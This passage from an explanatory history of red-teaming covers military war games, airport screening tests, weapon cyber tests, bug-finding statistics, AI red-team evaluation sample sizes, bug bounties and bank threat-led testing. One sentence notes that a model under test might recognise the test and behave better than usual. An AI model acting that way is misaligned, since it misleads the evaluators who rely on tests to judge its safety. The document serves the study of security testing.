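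Kernan's reply is weaker on the events after 29 July. The shortage of aircraft explains why the organisers scripted the landing, but a scripted landing can't show whether the concept works against an opponent. Kernan denied that the organisers had decided the outcome in advance, but the command's own final report, which Zenko quotes, conceded that the controllers had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory. The Defense Science Board called the event more a demonstration than an experiment. Kernan did tell reporters, however, that effects-based operations, one of the four main ideas under test, was not ready, and that the tools for another did not yet exist.

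By the time Red sank the fleet, its findings could no longer change the schedule. Kernan said that he would rather test such ideas in simulation, where the organisers can stop, reset and run the battle again. The command had held 39 smaller trials and other events over the previous two years, but testing early did not ensure that Red's findings were heeded. In one game in 2001, controllers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles. Blue's commander never knew where the missiles were, but the controllers assumed that future sensors would have found them. The command then told Congress that the game had supported its concepts.

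Japan's navy had done something similar in May 1942, when it rehearsed the Midway operation. According to the Board, Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, overruled the umpires when they ruled against the Japanese side. Someone asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank, and got only a vague answer. American carriers did appear there, and Japan lost the battle. The story comes from a book that two Japanese officers published in 1955, so hindsight may have shaped it.

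B. B. Bell, the general who lost the fleet, learned from Millennium Challenge. He told Zenko that he later had at least 20 red teams set up in his commands. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior officers and got no response, although Kernan told reporters in September that he had read it. The public had to wait until 2024, when the Pentagon released a partly censored copy. Nate Jones, then at a non-profit that campaigns for the release of government records, had asked for the report in 2013. Jones writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that five government bodies had reviewed it.

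### Airport tests before September 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration's red team started early. Bogdan Dzakovic, who led part of its work, writes in *The Paul Revere Forum* that the team tested checkpoints at a large number of American airports in 1998. In most cases it got guns and bombs past the screeners at least 85% of the time, and at one airport 97% of the time. He says the agency took no action and never sent the team back to test checkpoints in that way.

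In 1999 the team tested machines that scan checked bags for explosives and cost about a million dollars each. By Dzakovic's account, the results were so poor that his boss ordered the team to warn the agency's local managers several days before each visit. The order did nothing to fix the machines, and it made later results less informative because they showed how well an airport did when it expected a test.

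These figures come from a man in open dispute with his employer. He took his case to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistle-blowers, and it had the Department of Transportation investigate. In March 2003 the office sent the results to the President and Congress, saying they confirmed gross mismanagement of the red team and a resulting danger to public safety (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, 2003).

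The department's inspector general told the national commission on the attacks that airport security had significant weaknesses, but that there was also pressure to hold down its cost and limit its effect on flights (*IG Testifies Before National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*, 2003). Dzakovic blamed secrecy, which left few outsiders aware of the weaknesses and able to press for repairs. In *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003), he argued that secrecy can keep a weakness in place when the government itself is at fault.

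Canavan, a former head of the agency's security office, told the commission that he had fully supported red teams. He wanted the agency to plan improvements with airports and airlines instead of punishing their staff for failed tests. That might have led to more repairs, since people who expect punishment have a reason to dispute a finding, but someone would still have had to check that the repairs were made.

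By Dzakovic's account, the agency had known for about three years before the hijackings that its checkpoints usually missed the guns and bombs used in tests. Better checkpoints might still not have stopped the hijackers, who relied mainly on small knives.

### Known flaws in weapons and networks

By the 2010s, aircraft, ships and missiles ran on software, but the Pentagon had been slow to let testers attack it. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that many weapons had no high-level cybersecurity requirements until about 2014. In the same review, testing officials said that the offices in charge of those weapons had tried to avoid cyber tests, arguing that nobody should grade them on something they had not been asked to provide.

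Testing began after a long delay, but testers then found flaws quickly. Nearly all the major weapons that had operational tests between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that could defeat their missions. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Some systems ran commercial software whose default passwords nobody had changed, so testers could look them up on the internet.

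A Pentagon testing official objected that such times mean little, since a determined enemy could spend months on an attack. That is fair, but it makes the findings more worrying, because these teams usually had only days or weeks. One had just 41 hours because outside events cut its test short. The teams mostly used simple tools, and they couldn't test some parts of the weapons' networks because contractors owned them.

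The defenders often failed to notice the testers. One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected. Another rebooted a weapon's computers to imitate an attack, but the operators did not suspect one because unexplained crashes were normal. On one system the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but the crew had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red.

Repairs were even slower. On one system, testers found that the programme had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and they used the old flaws to take control again. Officials said they had a solution but had not put it in place, which they blamed on a contractor's error. On another system, a team exploited ten flaws that earlier testers had reported.

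GAO did not name the weapons. It chose its examples as illustrations, so 1 in 20 is not an average. The tests came late in development, but often early enough to allow repairs before the weapons entered service. Weapons are also harder to repair than office computers. One programme was supposed to install software patches within 21 days of their release, but testing a patch fully could take months, because a bad one might disable an aircraft or a missile.

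The Pentagon made cyber testing more rigorous in 2014 and strengthened its design requirements in 2015. GAO expected weapons designed under the new requirements to take many years to reach operational testing. Meanwhile the older weapons stay in service, and a new weapon that connects to an old one can inherit its weaknesses.

The Pentagon's own auditors found the same problem in its networks. In *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012), the DoD Office of Inspector General partly blamed the red teams, which had not reported their findings effectively to the organisations they attacked. Those organisations had not fixed every flaw either. Everyone concerned agreed with the recommendations and promised to act.

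More than seven years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) found that some flaws from the first audit were still open, along with newer ones. Units had not assessed how the flaws could affect their missions, had not budgeted for repairs, or had not passed the report to the people who could fix the flaws. Nobody in the department was responsible for making sure repairs happened. When the auditors asked US Southern Command to respond, it sent evidence of work on 19 of 41 flaws.

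The 2020 audit also found a shortage of red teams. In September 2019 the whole department had ten accredited cyber red teams. They had not kept up with requests, and demand was growing. The department had never worked out how many teams it needed. A programme that wanted an early test might therefore have had to wait. Teams also had less time for untested systems when they repeated old attacks on systems that had not been repaired.

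### Independence and access

Officials who disliked a cyber test often said it was unrealistic. Some told GAO that the testers had received more information about the system than an enemy would have. The testers and the National Security Agency replied that a capable enemy has far more time and money than a test team, and that the extra information makes up for this. On that view, the information replaces what an enemy could learn through months of spying. AI developers face the same choice when they decide how much of a model to show outside testers.

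The blue team usually controls the red team's access to information, which puts the red team's independence at risk. A red team that depends on the builders' goodwill for drawings and explanations has a reason not to offend them, and after enough meetings it may come to share their assumptions. The Defense Science Board thought that much of the difficulty of red-teaming lay in managing this trade-off between access and independence. Missile-defence teams that worked apart from the builders stayed independent but had little influence on the design. The agency also wanted teams that constantly exchanged detailed information with the builders, but the Board's impression was that such teams were hard to sustain.

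Van Riper had every connection to Blue's data removed from his computer and hid his plans even from the man playing Red's government. This protected the surprise attack, but Kernan said it also left Van Riper unaware of some of the limits on aircraft and ships that the organisers had to work within. A liaison officer who knew those limits and did not report to Blue might have settled some of the disputes before the game began.

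The Navy's submarine team had both access and independence, because the official it reported to did not run the programme it studied. Seeing a programme's drawings does not by itself make a team dependent, but the risk is greater when the people who supply them also control the team's budget or edit its report.

Before his experiment, Sandoz also tried what he called transparent war games. One side explained its planned moves while the other listened and wrote down improvements to its own plan, then they switched roles. Both sides learned something, and neither was in charge of the other. Once the real trials began, he wanted a separate control group to decide what each side could know. He thought it mattered most to keep information from Blue, because a defender who knows too much about the coming attack has less reason to invent anything.

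## What a search for flaws can show: the arithmetic since 1999

A red team with a sympathetic boss, full access and plenty of money will still miss flaws, including some that an enemy finds. Schell explained why the defender is at a disadvantage, and later researchers calculated how large the disadvantage is and when it shrinks.

### One attacker against a hundred million hours

The best-known calculation is in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (not the James Anderson of the 1972 panel). He imagined a product the size of Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to steal a list of informers. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to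 stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the work of the commercial evaluation laboratories.

Paddy should find one bug a year, since 1,000,000 bugs × 1,000 hours ÷ 1,000,000,000 hours = 1. The chance that Brian finds any particular bug in *T* hours is 1 − e<sup>−*T*/1,000,000,000</sup>. Anderson gives Brian 10 million hours a year and has him find 100,000 bugs, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. These figures are inconsistent, because in 10 million hours Brian would find about 9,950 bugs and have a 1% chance of finding Paddy's. The argument requires 100 million hours, in which he would find about 95,000 bugs and have a 9.5% chance.

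Anderson adds that Brian will find Paddy's bug after ten years. Even at 100 million hours a year, the chance that Brian will have found it by then is only 63%. Paddy will also have about ten bugs by that time, and the chance that Brian knows all ten is about 1%. Anderson's conclusion therefore still holds after the corrections, and Brian is slightly worse off than the paper suggests.

If Brian starts earlier and has two years of work behind him instead of one, his chance of knowing a given bug rises only from 9.5% to 18%. He would need about three billion hours, or thirty years, to reach 95%. If he repairs everything he finds in the first year and then stops, Paddy will need about 1,105 hours per bug instead of 1,000.

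All this assumes that the bugs are equally hard to find, that both men search at random, and that neither man's finds make the other's more likely. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the bugs are easy and each turn up once in a million hours of searching. Paddy now expects to find two bugs a year, one easy and one hard. Brian is practically certain to find every easy bug, so he will know about 55% of what Paddy finds. If Brian fixes the easy bugs before Paddy starts, Paddy still finds about one hard bug a year. Bugs may also cluster in one part of the program. If both men search there, their finds will overlap more, but if Paddy searches a part that Brian ignores, Brian will find none of the bugs that Paddy finds there.

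Anderson considered three ways the defender might overcome the attacker's advantage. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, in which case Paddy needs 100 volunteers, each testing as much as he does, to find one a year. That is still far less effort than Brian's. One repair may remove many bugs, as when a new compiler prevents a whole class of memory errors. Or the builders can make the security-critical part so small that testers can find all its bugs, which was the idea behind the security kernel. Anderson doubted that companies would do this soon, because it makes applications harder to write, and a company selling an operating system needs people to write them.

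### Why returns to testing fall

Anderson had already worked on a related puzzle with a software entrepreneur and a physicist. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) asked why large programs become reliable so slowly. If a random test triggers a particular bug with probability *x*, the chance that the bug is still undetected after *t* tests is e<sup>−*xt*</sup>, which soon becomes tiny. A program with one bug should therefore improve quickly. But a researcher named Adams studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that the failure rate fell only as *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant, so doubling the testing halved the rate.

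This happens because the bugs in a large program show up at very different rates. After *t* tests, the testers have removed nearly all the bugs that show up much more often than once in *t* tests. Much rarer bugs remain but cause few failures, so most of the remaining failures come from bugs that show up about once in *t* tests. Ten times as much testing removes most of those, and most failures then come from the next, rarer group.

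If each tenfold range of frequencies contains about the same number of bugs, the failure rates of the bugs remaining after *t* tests add up to *k*/*t*. The number of bugs found then grows with the logarithm of *t*. With *k* = 100, testers would find about 230 bugs between the 10,000th and the 100,000th test, and would need another 900,000 tests to find 230 more.

By this reasoning, a program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing. Brady and colleagues argue that this is the best case and that the result will usually be worse. They also show that testing removes only the minimum number of bugs needed for the program to pass the tests, which they call a version of Murphy's law. Bugs remain outside the area the testers concentrate on, and may cause failures when someone uses the program differently.

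This also explains why, as Schell had noticed, a new team tends to find new holes. One team improves the program rapidly and then reaches diminishing returns, but only in the area where it has been looking. A second team with different habits looks elsewhere and starts out finding flaws quickly. Brady and colleagues therefore recommend that test teams work in parallel rather than one after another, which is nearly the opposite of hiring the same penetration testers every year.

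The theory is about failures in random tests, but an attacker doesn't test at random and needs only one serious bug, however low the overall failure rate. The slow improvement doesn't depend on perfect repairs, though. Brady and colleagues say a similar analysis holds if repairs remove only 85% of the bugs that testers find.

### Records of real flaws

On this theory, a new product should be easiest to attack just after its release, when the common bugs are still in it. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, tested this on 700 releases of 38 widely used products, including operating systems, browsers and servers. Using flaws publicly disclosed from 1999 to early 2008, they compared the time until each release's first exploitable flaw became public with the time from that flaw to the next.

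The wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and second in 431 releases, or 62%. It would have been longer about half the time if people found flaws at a steady rate, and less than half the time if they found the easy flaws first. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, or 1.8 for major releases. The researchers called the period before the first flaw was found the honeymoon. They thought attackers needed time to become familiar with a product, since releases that reused older code had shorter honeymoons.

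The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Clark and colleagues give separate median ratios of 1.23 for open-source and 1.48 for closed-source products, and it is hard to see how the overall median could be higher than both. They also counted only public disclosures, so a spy who found a flaw in the first week and kept quiet would not have ended the honeymoon. Still, a red team that already knows the product has an advantage in those months that it won't have later, and it loses most of that advantage if it spends the months waiting for a contract.

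In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter took up the separate question of whether old code gets safer. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers gave security unusual priority. They traced 140 flaws through fifteen versions and seven and a half years, searching past source code to find when each was introduced. Of these, 87 were already in the May 1998 version, where the study began. The developers had carried out an extensive security audit shortly before that version and repaired numerous flaws.

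It took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of the original flaws. Reports fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only one, a logarithmic model, fitted acceptably. Under that model, the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. That agrees with the slow improvement Brady and colleagues had predicted, but Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline may have come from researchers losing interest.

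Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had looked at other systems in 2004 and could not rule out that people kept finding flaws at a constant rate for long periods. If so, finding and patching flaws had done little to improve the software. Ozment and Schechter had more exact dates for when flaws entered the code. That is a good reason to prefer their result for OpenBSD, but not to extend it to products whose makers care less about security. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine. Both became less vulnerable with age, but newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

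None of these studies could count the flaws that attackers kept secret. RAND came closer by using a private flaw-finding group's records of 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, from 2002 to 2016. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that the flaws remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average, with a likely range for the average of 5.39 to 8.84 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter remained unknown for more than nine and a half years. The group usually needed about three weeks to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

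RAND also estimated how often somebody else found and published one of the group's flaws. According to Ablon's conference slides, the researchers divided the 14 years into equal intervals. At the end of each, they counted how many flaws in the group's stock had become public, removed those and carried the rest forward. The median share made public was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. When they treated the whole 14 years as one interval, the share was 40%.

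Anderson's hypothetical defender had a 9.5% chance of finding a given flaw in a year, so his example was plausible. But the RAND figures describe only one group's collection. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that they measure how often a flaw became public, while critics of government secrecy worry more about how often a foreign intelligence service finds it and keeps it secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an employee of Exodus, a company that sells exploits, disputed RAND's long lifetimes and put the average closer to one year. The two estimates may describe different kinds of exploits, since the few flaws in RAND's data that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

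Two people who report bugs to the same company are more likely to find the same one. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that 12.7% of them had reports from at least two independent parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. These figures are revised; the first version gave higher rates for the browsers, partly because the researchers had counted duplicate reports filed by Google's automatic testing software. An earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 found a rate of just under 8%.

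For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, had existed for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. Such timing would be very unlikely if people searched at random. A new tool or news story probably leads many of them to the same code, so a red team that has just found a flaw has less time for repairs than the yearly averages suggest.

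### What a clean result rules out

Different arithmetic applies when a search finds nothing. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of uses, and a tester runs *n* independent trials that resemble real use, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. When *p* is 3/*n*, this is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%. So after *n* trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

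The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 3/*n* or more, a clean run would happen at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/*n*, because that chance also depends on what one believed before the test.

Ten thousand clean trials put the failure rate below 3 in 10,000. If people then use the system 100 million times, it could still fail up to 30,000 times. To lower that limit to 30, the tester would need ten million clean trials.

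The bound gets looser when the trials resemble one another. AI testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 and the answers within a family are weakly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), the prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

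The bound fails when an adversary picks the inputs. Suppose one possible input in a billion makes the system fail. Ten thousand random trials have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it, and 100 million ordinary users would probably never meet it. An attacker who discovers that input can send it every time, which makes the failure rate 100% for him. The trap door that Irvine described works like this. Security against an attacker depends on how much work it takes to find a bad input, and the number of random trials without a failure is weak evidence of that.

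### What red-team tests of AI models can prove

AI developers often report that a model produced no harmful answers to some set of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, calculates how far such a report should change anyone's mind. Kaur supposes that the model produces a certain harm either at a worrying rate or at half that rate, which counts as acceptable, and computes how much more likely a clean result is at the lower rate.

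Take someone who begins by thinking the two equally likely, and a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is the worse one from 50% to about 7%. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance falls only to about 44%. Kaur's table of required sample sizes shows how quickly the cost of reassurance rises:

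| Worrying rate | Clean trials to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column applies depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the last column. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most anyone can run. With that many trials, a clean result can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur wants developers to stop building larger prompt sets and rely on other kinds of evidence. The paper does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, because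 nobody has good measurements.

The eight test sets that Kaur examined had between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Sets of that size can provide useful information about common harms, which is the paper's answer to critics who think such tests are worthless. Comparing two models is harder. If one model fails on 1 in 100 prompts and another fails half as often, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more than any of the eight sets contained.

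Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is true in the example with a worrying rate of 1 in 100, but it is easy to misread because both results are reassuring there. Even the acceptable model should fail two or three times in 520 prompts, so a single failure lowers the chance that the model is the worse one from 50% to about 13%, and a clean result lowers it further. Kaur acknowledges in the body of the paper that a single failure is reassuring in this case. For a harm that nobody would tolerate even once, the comparison is the wrong one. A failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model is capable of the harm, as Karger and Schell's break-in proved that Multics had a hole, while a clean result is almost no evidence that the model is incapable of it.

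The test prompts may also be unlike those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. By a standard measure of similarity, the test prompts were about three times as close to one another as to the users' questions. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks, so this doesn't show that the test prompts are unlike them.

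Developers often leave out numbers that readers need. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal to 4 of 328 test prompts. It had sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is what a user experiences. Kaur found only one result in nine such documents from AI developers that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

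Most of this concerns fixed lists of prompts, but a skilled red team changes its attack as it learns. Kaur treats each such campaign as one trial, however many prompts it uses, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If a model has a 50% chance of being unsafe before the campaign, a failed campaign lowers that chance to 10%. With a fixed list, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts when the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000.

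If the same team would also break 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns would tell us less than that one did. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't make a red team's failure informative. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by Chouldechova and colleagues, raises a broader doubt by examining when success rates measure a model's safety or an attack's strength at all.

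Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the formula. To measure the real ones, a developer has to give the red team a model known to be unsafe and see how often the team catches it. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never publish the catch rate. Even a published rate could be too high, since the model under test might recognise the test and behave better than usual.

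The Multics team ran something like this check in the 1970s. It told Honeywell that it had planted a trap door, and Honeywell still could not find it. If Honeywell had searched Multics for an enemy's trap doors and reported none, the Air Force would have had little reason to feel safer.

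## Commercial security tests earlier and more often, 1998 to 2026

Finding no flaws in a finished program does little to prove that it is secure. McGraw (1998), in *Testing for security during development*, urged commercial developers to start looking for flaws earlier. At the time, companies usually had a tiger team attack their networks after release, then patched the holes it had used. McGraw wanted them to borrow methods from the makers of safety-critical software, such as fault injection, in which testers corrupt a program's data while it runs and watch what happens. McGraw assumed that a large share of break-ins exploit mistakes made during development, but described this as a general belief and did not measure it. McGraw (2002), in *Building Secure Software*, wrote that developers can't add security to a product as an afterthought.

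Willis Ware's group had asked for much the same thing in 1970, but in a classified report on military systems. Commercial companies began to act on the idea after 2000 and also tried several ways to find and fix flaws faster after release.

### Attacking the design

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's server software. In January 2002 Bill Gates told the company's staff to put security ahead of new features. The Windows developers stopped writing new code for about two months to train and to review their existing code. By 2004 Microsoft had turned this effort into a compulsory programme, the Security Development Lifecycle.

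The programme includes threat modelling, which developers can do before they write any code. The designers of an online shop, for example, draw a diagram of the shop's parts and the data that moves between them, and mark each point where data arrives from someone they have no reason to trust. At each point they go through a list of possible attacks, asking whether someone could pretend to be another customer, change the data, read it, or shut the service down. Suppose the plan is to send a new password to any address that a customer types in. Asking about impersonation exposes this flaw while the designers can still correct it by changing a sentence in the plan, so its start delay is zero or less.

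Threat modelling can't find coding errors, because it happens before the code is written. The programme has later checks for those errors, including tools that scan new code for dangerous patterns and a security review before release. These checks mainly shorten the discovery delay.

Microsoft counted 66 flaws disclosed in Windows Vista during its first year, 45% fewer than the 119 in the first year of Windows XP, which it had released before the programme began. But as with OpenBSD, the count doesn't show how hard people were looking for flaws.

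Google reports a bigger change in memory errors, which fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in its Android phone system in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after its developers began writing most new code in languages that prevent such errors. This is again a company's count of flaws in its own product, but the mechanism is clear. Ross Anderson had suggested this kind of remedy in 2001.

### Bug bounties and disclosure deadlines

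A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws. The company lists the systems they may attack, promises not to sue anyone who follows the rules, and usually pays only the first person to report each flaw. Netscape ran an early one in 1995 for a test version of its browser. Most bounties now cover products already in use, so they don't reduce the start delay, but they do shorten the discovery delay by adding searchers with different habits, much as Brady and colleagues recommended.

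Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner studied the bounty programs for the Chrome and Firefox browsers in 2013. Over three years, each program had cost about as much as employing one security researcher and had uncovered roughly a quarter of the flaws fixed in released versions of its browser. This is good evidence that the bounties were cheap, but it doesn't show how much later the companies would have found the same flaws without them.

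Bug bounties still need people to read the reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty after a flood of worthless reports written with AI.

Disclosure deadlines are meant to shorten the repair delay. A researcher reports a flaw privately and tells the company when the details will become public. A company that misses the deadline has to explain to its customers why they are exposed. Since 2014, Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, has given companies 90 days to fix them. When a company meets the deadline, the team has since 2021 generally waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it.

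Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosure made a software company almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero's figures are consistent with this. Companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018.

A deadline is less useful when nobody knows how to fix the flaw. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that has no general fix. The industry blocks the particular attacks it knows about and tries to make others harder to carry out. Publishing the details of such a flaw warns users, but may also expose them to better-informed attackers for years.

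### Joint exercises and continuous testing

In a conventional red team exercise, the defenders may learn what they missed only from a report weeks later. Majumdar and colleagues describe a newer practice called purple teaming, in which the red and blue teams work together. The red team might copy passwords from a computer's memory, then stop and ask what the defenders saw. If no alarm went off, the defenders write a new detection rule and the red team repeats the attack, perhaps the same afternoon. This can cut the delay in repairing detection from months to hours, although the weakness that let the attackers in may still be there.

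Most claims about how well these exercises work come from the firms that sell them. Outside figures show that defenders have improved, but not why. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that organisations detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, up from 43% the year before. SecurityWeek reports that the median time an intruder went undetected fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025. Some of that fall probably reflects the growth of extortion, since criminals who demand a ransom have to reveal the break-in.

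Continuous automated testing uses programs to run attacks on a schedule or whenever the software changes. *Software development has evolved, but security testing has not*, an article in the trade press, compares this to engineers regularly testing random deliveries of concrete at a building site. It argues that security testers should give developers tests they can run, because a report describes only the version the testers saw. A test that runs on every change also catches an old flaw if a programmer accidentally brings it back.

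The best public evidence comes from fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of malformed inputs to other software and records the crashes. Google has run a free fuzzing service for open-source projects since 2016. Zhen Yu Ding and Claire Le Goues examined 23,907 bugs that the service had found in 316 projects. The service often found bugs soon after programmers introduced them, and developers often fixed them quickly. But fuzzing works best on errors that cause a crash, so it would probably not detect the badly planned password reset.

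AI has widened what automated tests can look for. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that a pilot by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used frontier models to search government code and found hundreds of potential issues. Each one needs checking to confirm whether it is a flaw.

### Threat emulation and ATT&CK

A red team with a few weeks has to choose which attacks to try. In threat emulation, the team bases that choice on what known attackers have done. The usual reference is ATT&CK, a public catalogue begun in 2013 and published in 2015 by MITRE, the non-profit that had helped with the attack on Multics. ATT&CK sorts attacks by purpose, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and lists the techniques attackers have used for each. Every entry has a number and a description, and most include the names of groups that have used the technique and ways to detect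 it.

A red team picks a group that might plausibly attack its employer. It collects published reports of that group's break-ins, matches each step to an entry in the catalogue, and carries out the steps in order. The defenders record which ones they blocked or noticed. Because the steps have fixed numbers, another team can repeat the exercise a year later and compare the results. Pentagon officials had often dismissed cyber tests as unrealistic, but managers who are reluctant to act find that harder to do when the red team has copied a recent break-in at a competitor.

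The catalogue normally lists a technique only after an attacker has used it, a victim has noticed, and somebody has published an account. These steps can take a long time with the attackers who matter most. According to Kutscher, spies who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90. A red team that copies published attacks could easily be more than a year behind such a group. The Pentagon's missile-defence engineers had the same problem when they designed against threats that intelligence agencies had already seen.

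An attacker can carry out most techniques in the catalogue in several ways, so a defender who treats it as a checklist may detect one way and miss the rest.

The argument for threat emulation is that most attackers don't need new techniques. The NCSC's review of the year to August 2026 found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or exploitation of a remote service. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* lists these routes, and ATT&CK has entries for all of them. A company that can't stop a familiar phishing email gains little from a red team that invents attacks. The 88% figure covers only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it probably underrepresents careful spies.

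Red teams that copy known attacks can leave a gap in their testing of AI systems. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 69 papers on conventional cyber red teams, none of which described a team exploiting an AI component. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. The researchers could confirm that attackers had used only a handful of them, which left these red teams few known attacks to copy.

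### Threat-led tests of banks

Financial regulators have made threat emulation an official procedure. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with a common framework called TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for the financial firms that authorities select. The schemes differ in detail, but under the EU rules a test goes roughly like this:

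1. The bank appoints a small control team, and almost nobody else there knows about the test. The control team and the authority agree which critical functions the attackers will target.
2. An outside intelligence firm works out who might attack this particular bank and what they could learn about it. From this work the control team selects at least three scenarios.
3. The red team attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it some help, such as a working login, so that it can test the defences further in.
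4. The red team reveals itself to the defenders. Both sides write reports and go back over the attack together, and the bank sends the authority a plan for repairs.

The procedure addresses several of the problems that weakened military red teams. The authority is outside the bank's management, the testers get help when they need it, and someone is accountable for the repairs. One scenario may also be based on a threat that nobody has seen yet, which makes the test less dependent on past attacks.

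The EU rules require a test at least every three years, although an authority can ask a firm to test more or less often. In Britain, supervisors decide when a firm takes part. Microsoft publishes security updates every month, which makes 36 rounds of changes between tests three years apart, and some firms change their own code far more often than that. If a flaw enters a bank's systems at a random time in those three years, the next test comes 18 months later on average, and it may not find the flaw.

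The comparison is a little unfair, because these tests cover the whole organisation. A bank's ability to notice an intruder and its staff's knowledge of whom to call change more slowly than its code. The EU act also requires more ordinary tests, at least yearly, on all systems that support critical functions. But in three years, the people who learned from the last exercise may have left.

Regulators publish little that would show whether the tests make banks safer. The Bank of England's summaries of CBEST results describe common weaknesses, such as poor passwords and badly configured systems, without naming the banks, so outsiders can't compare one bank's results from one test to the next. The first three-year period under the EU act does not end until January 2028.

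### Exploitation before the patch

Attackers have sped up too. Mandiant's average time to exploit runs from the day a patch becomes available to the first known use of the flaw in an attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the figures for 2018, 2024 and 2025. Those for the years between 2018 and 2024 come from Mandiant's earlier analyses.

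| Period | Average days from patch to first known exploitation |
|---|---|
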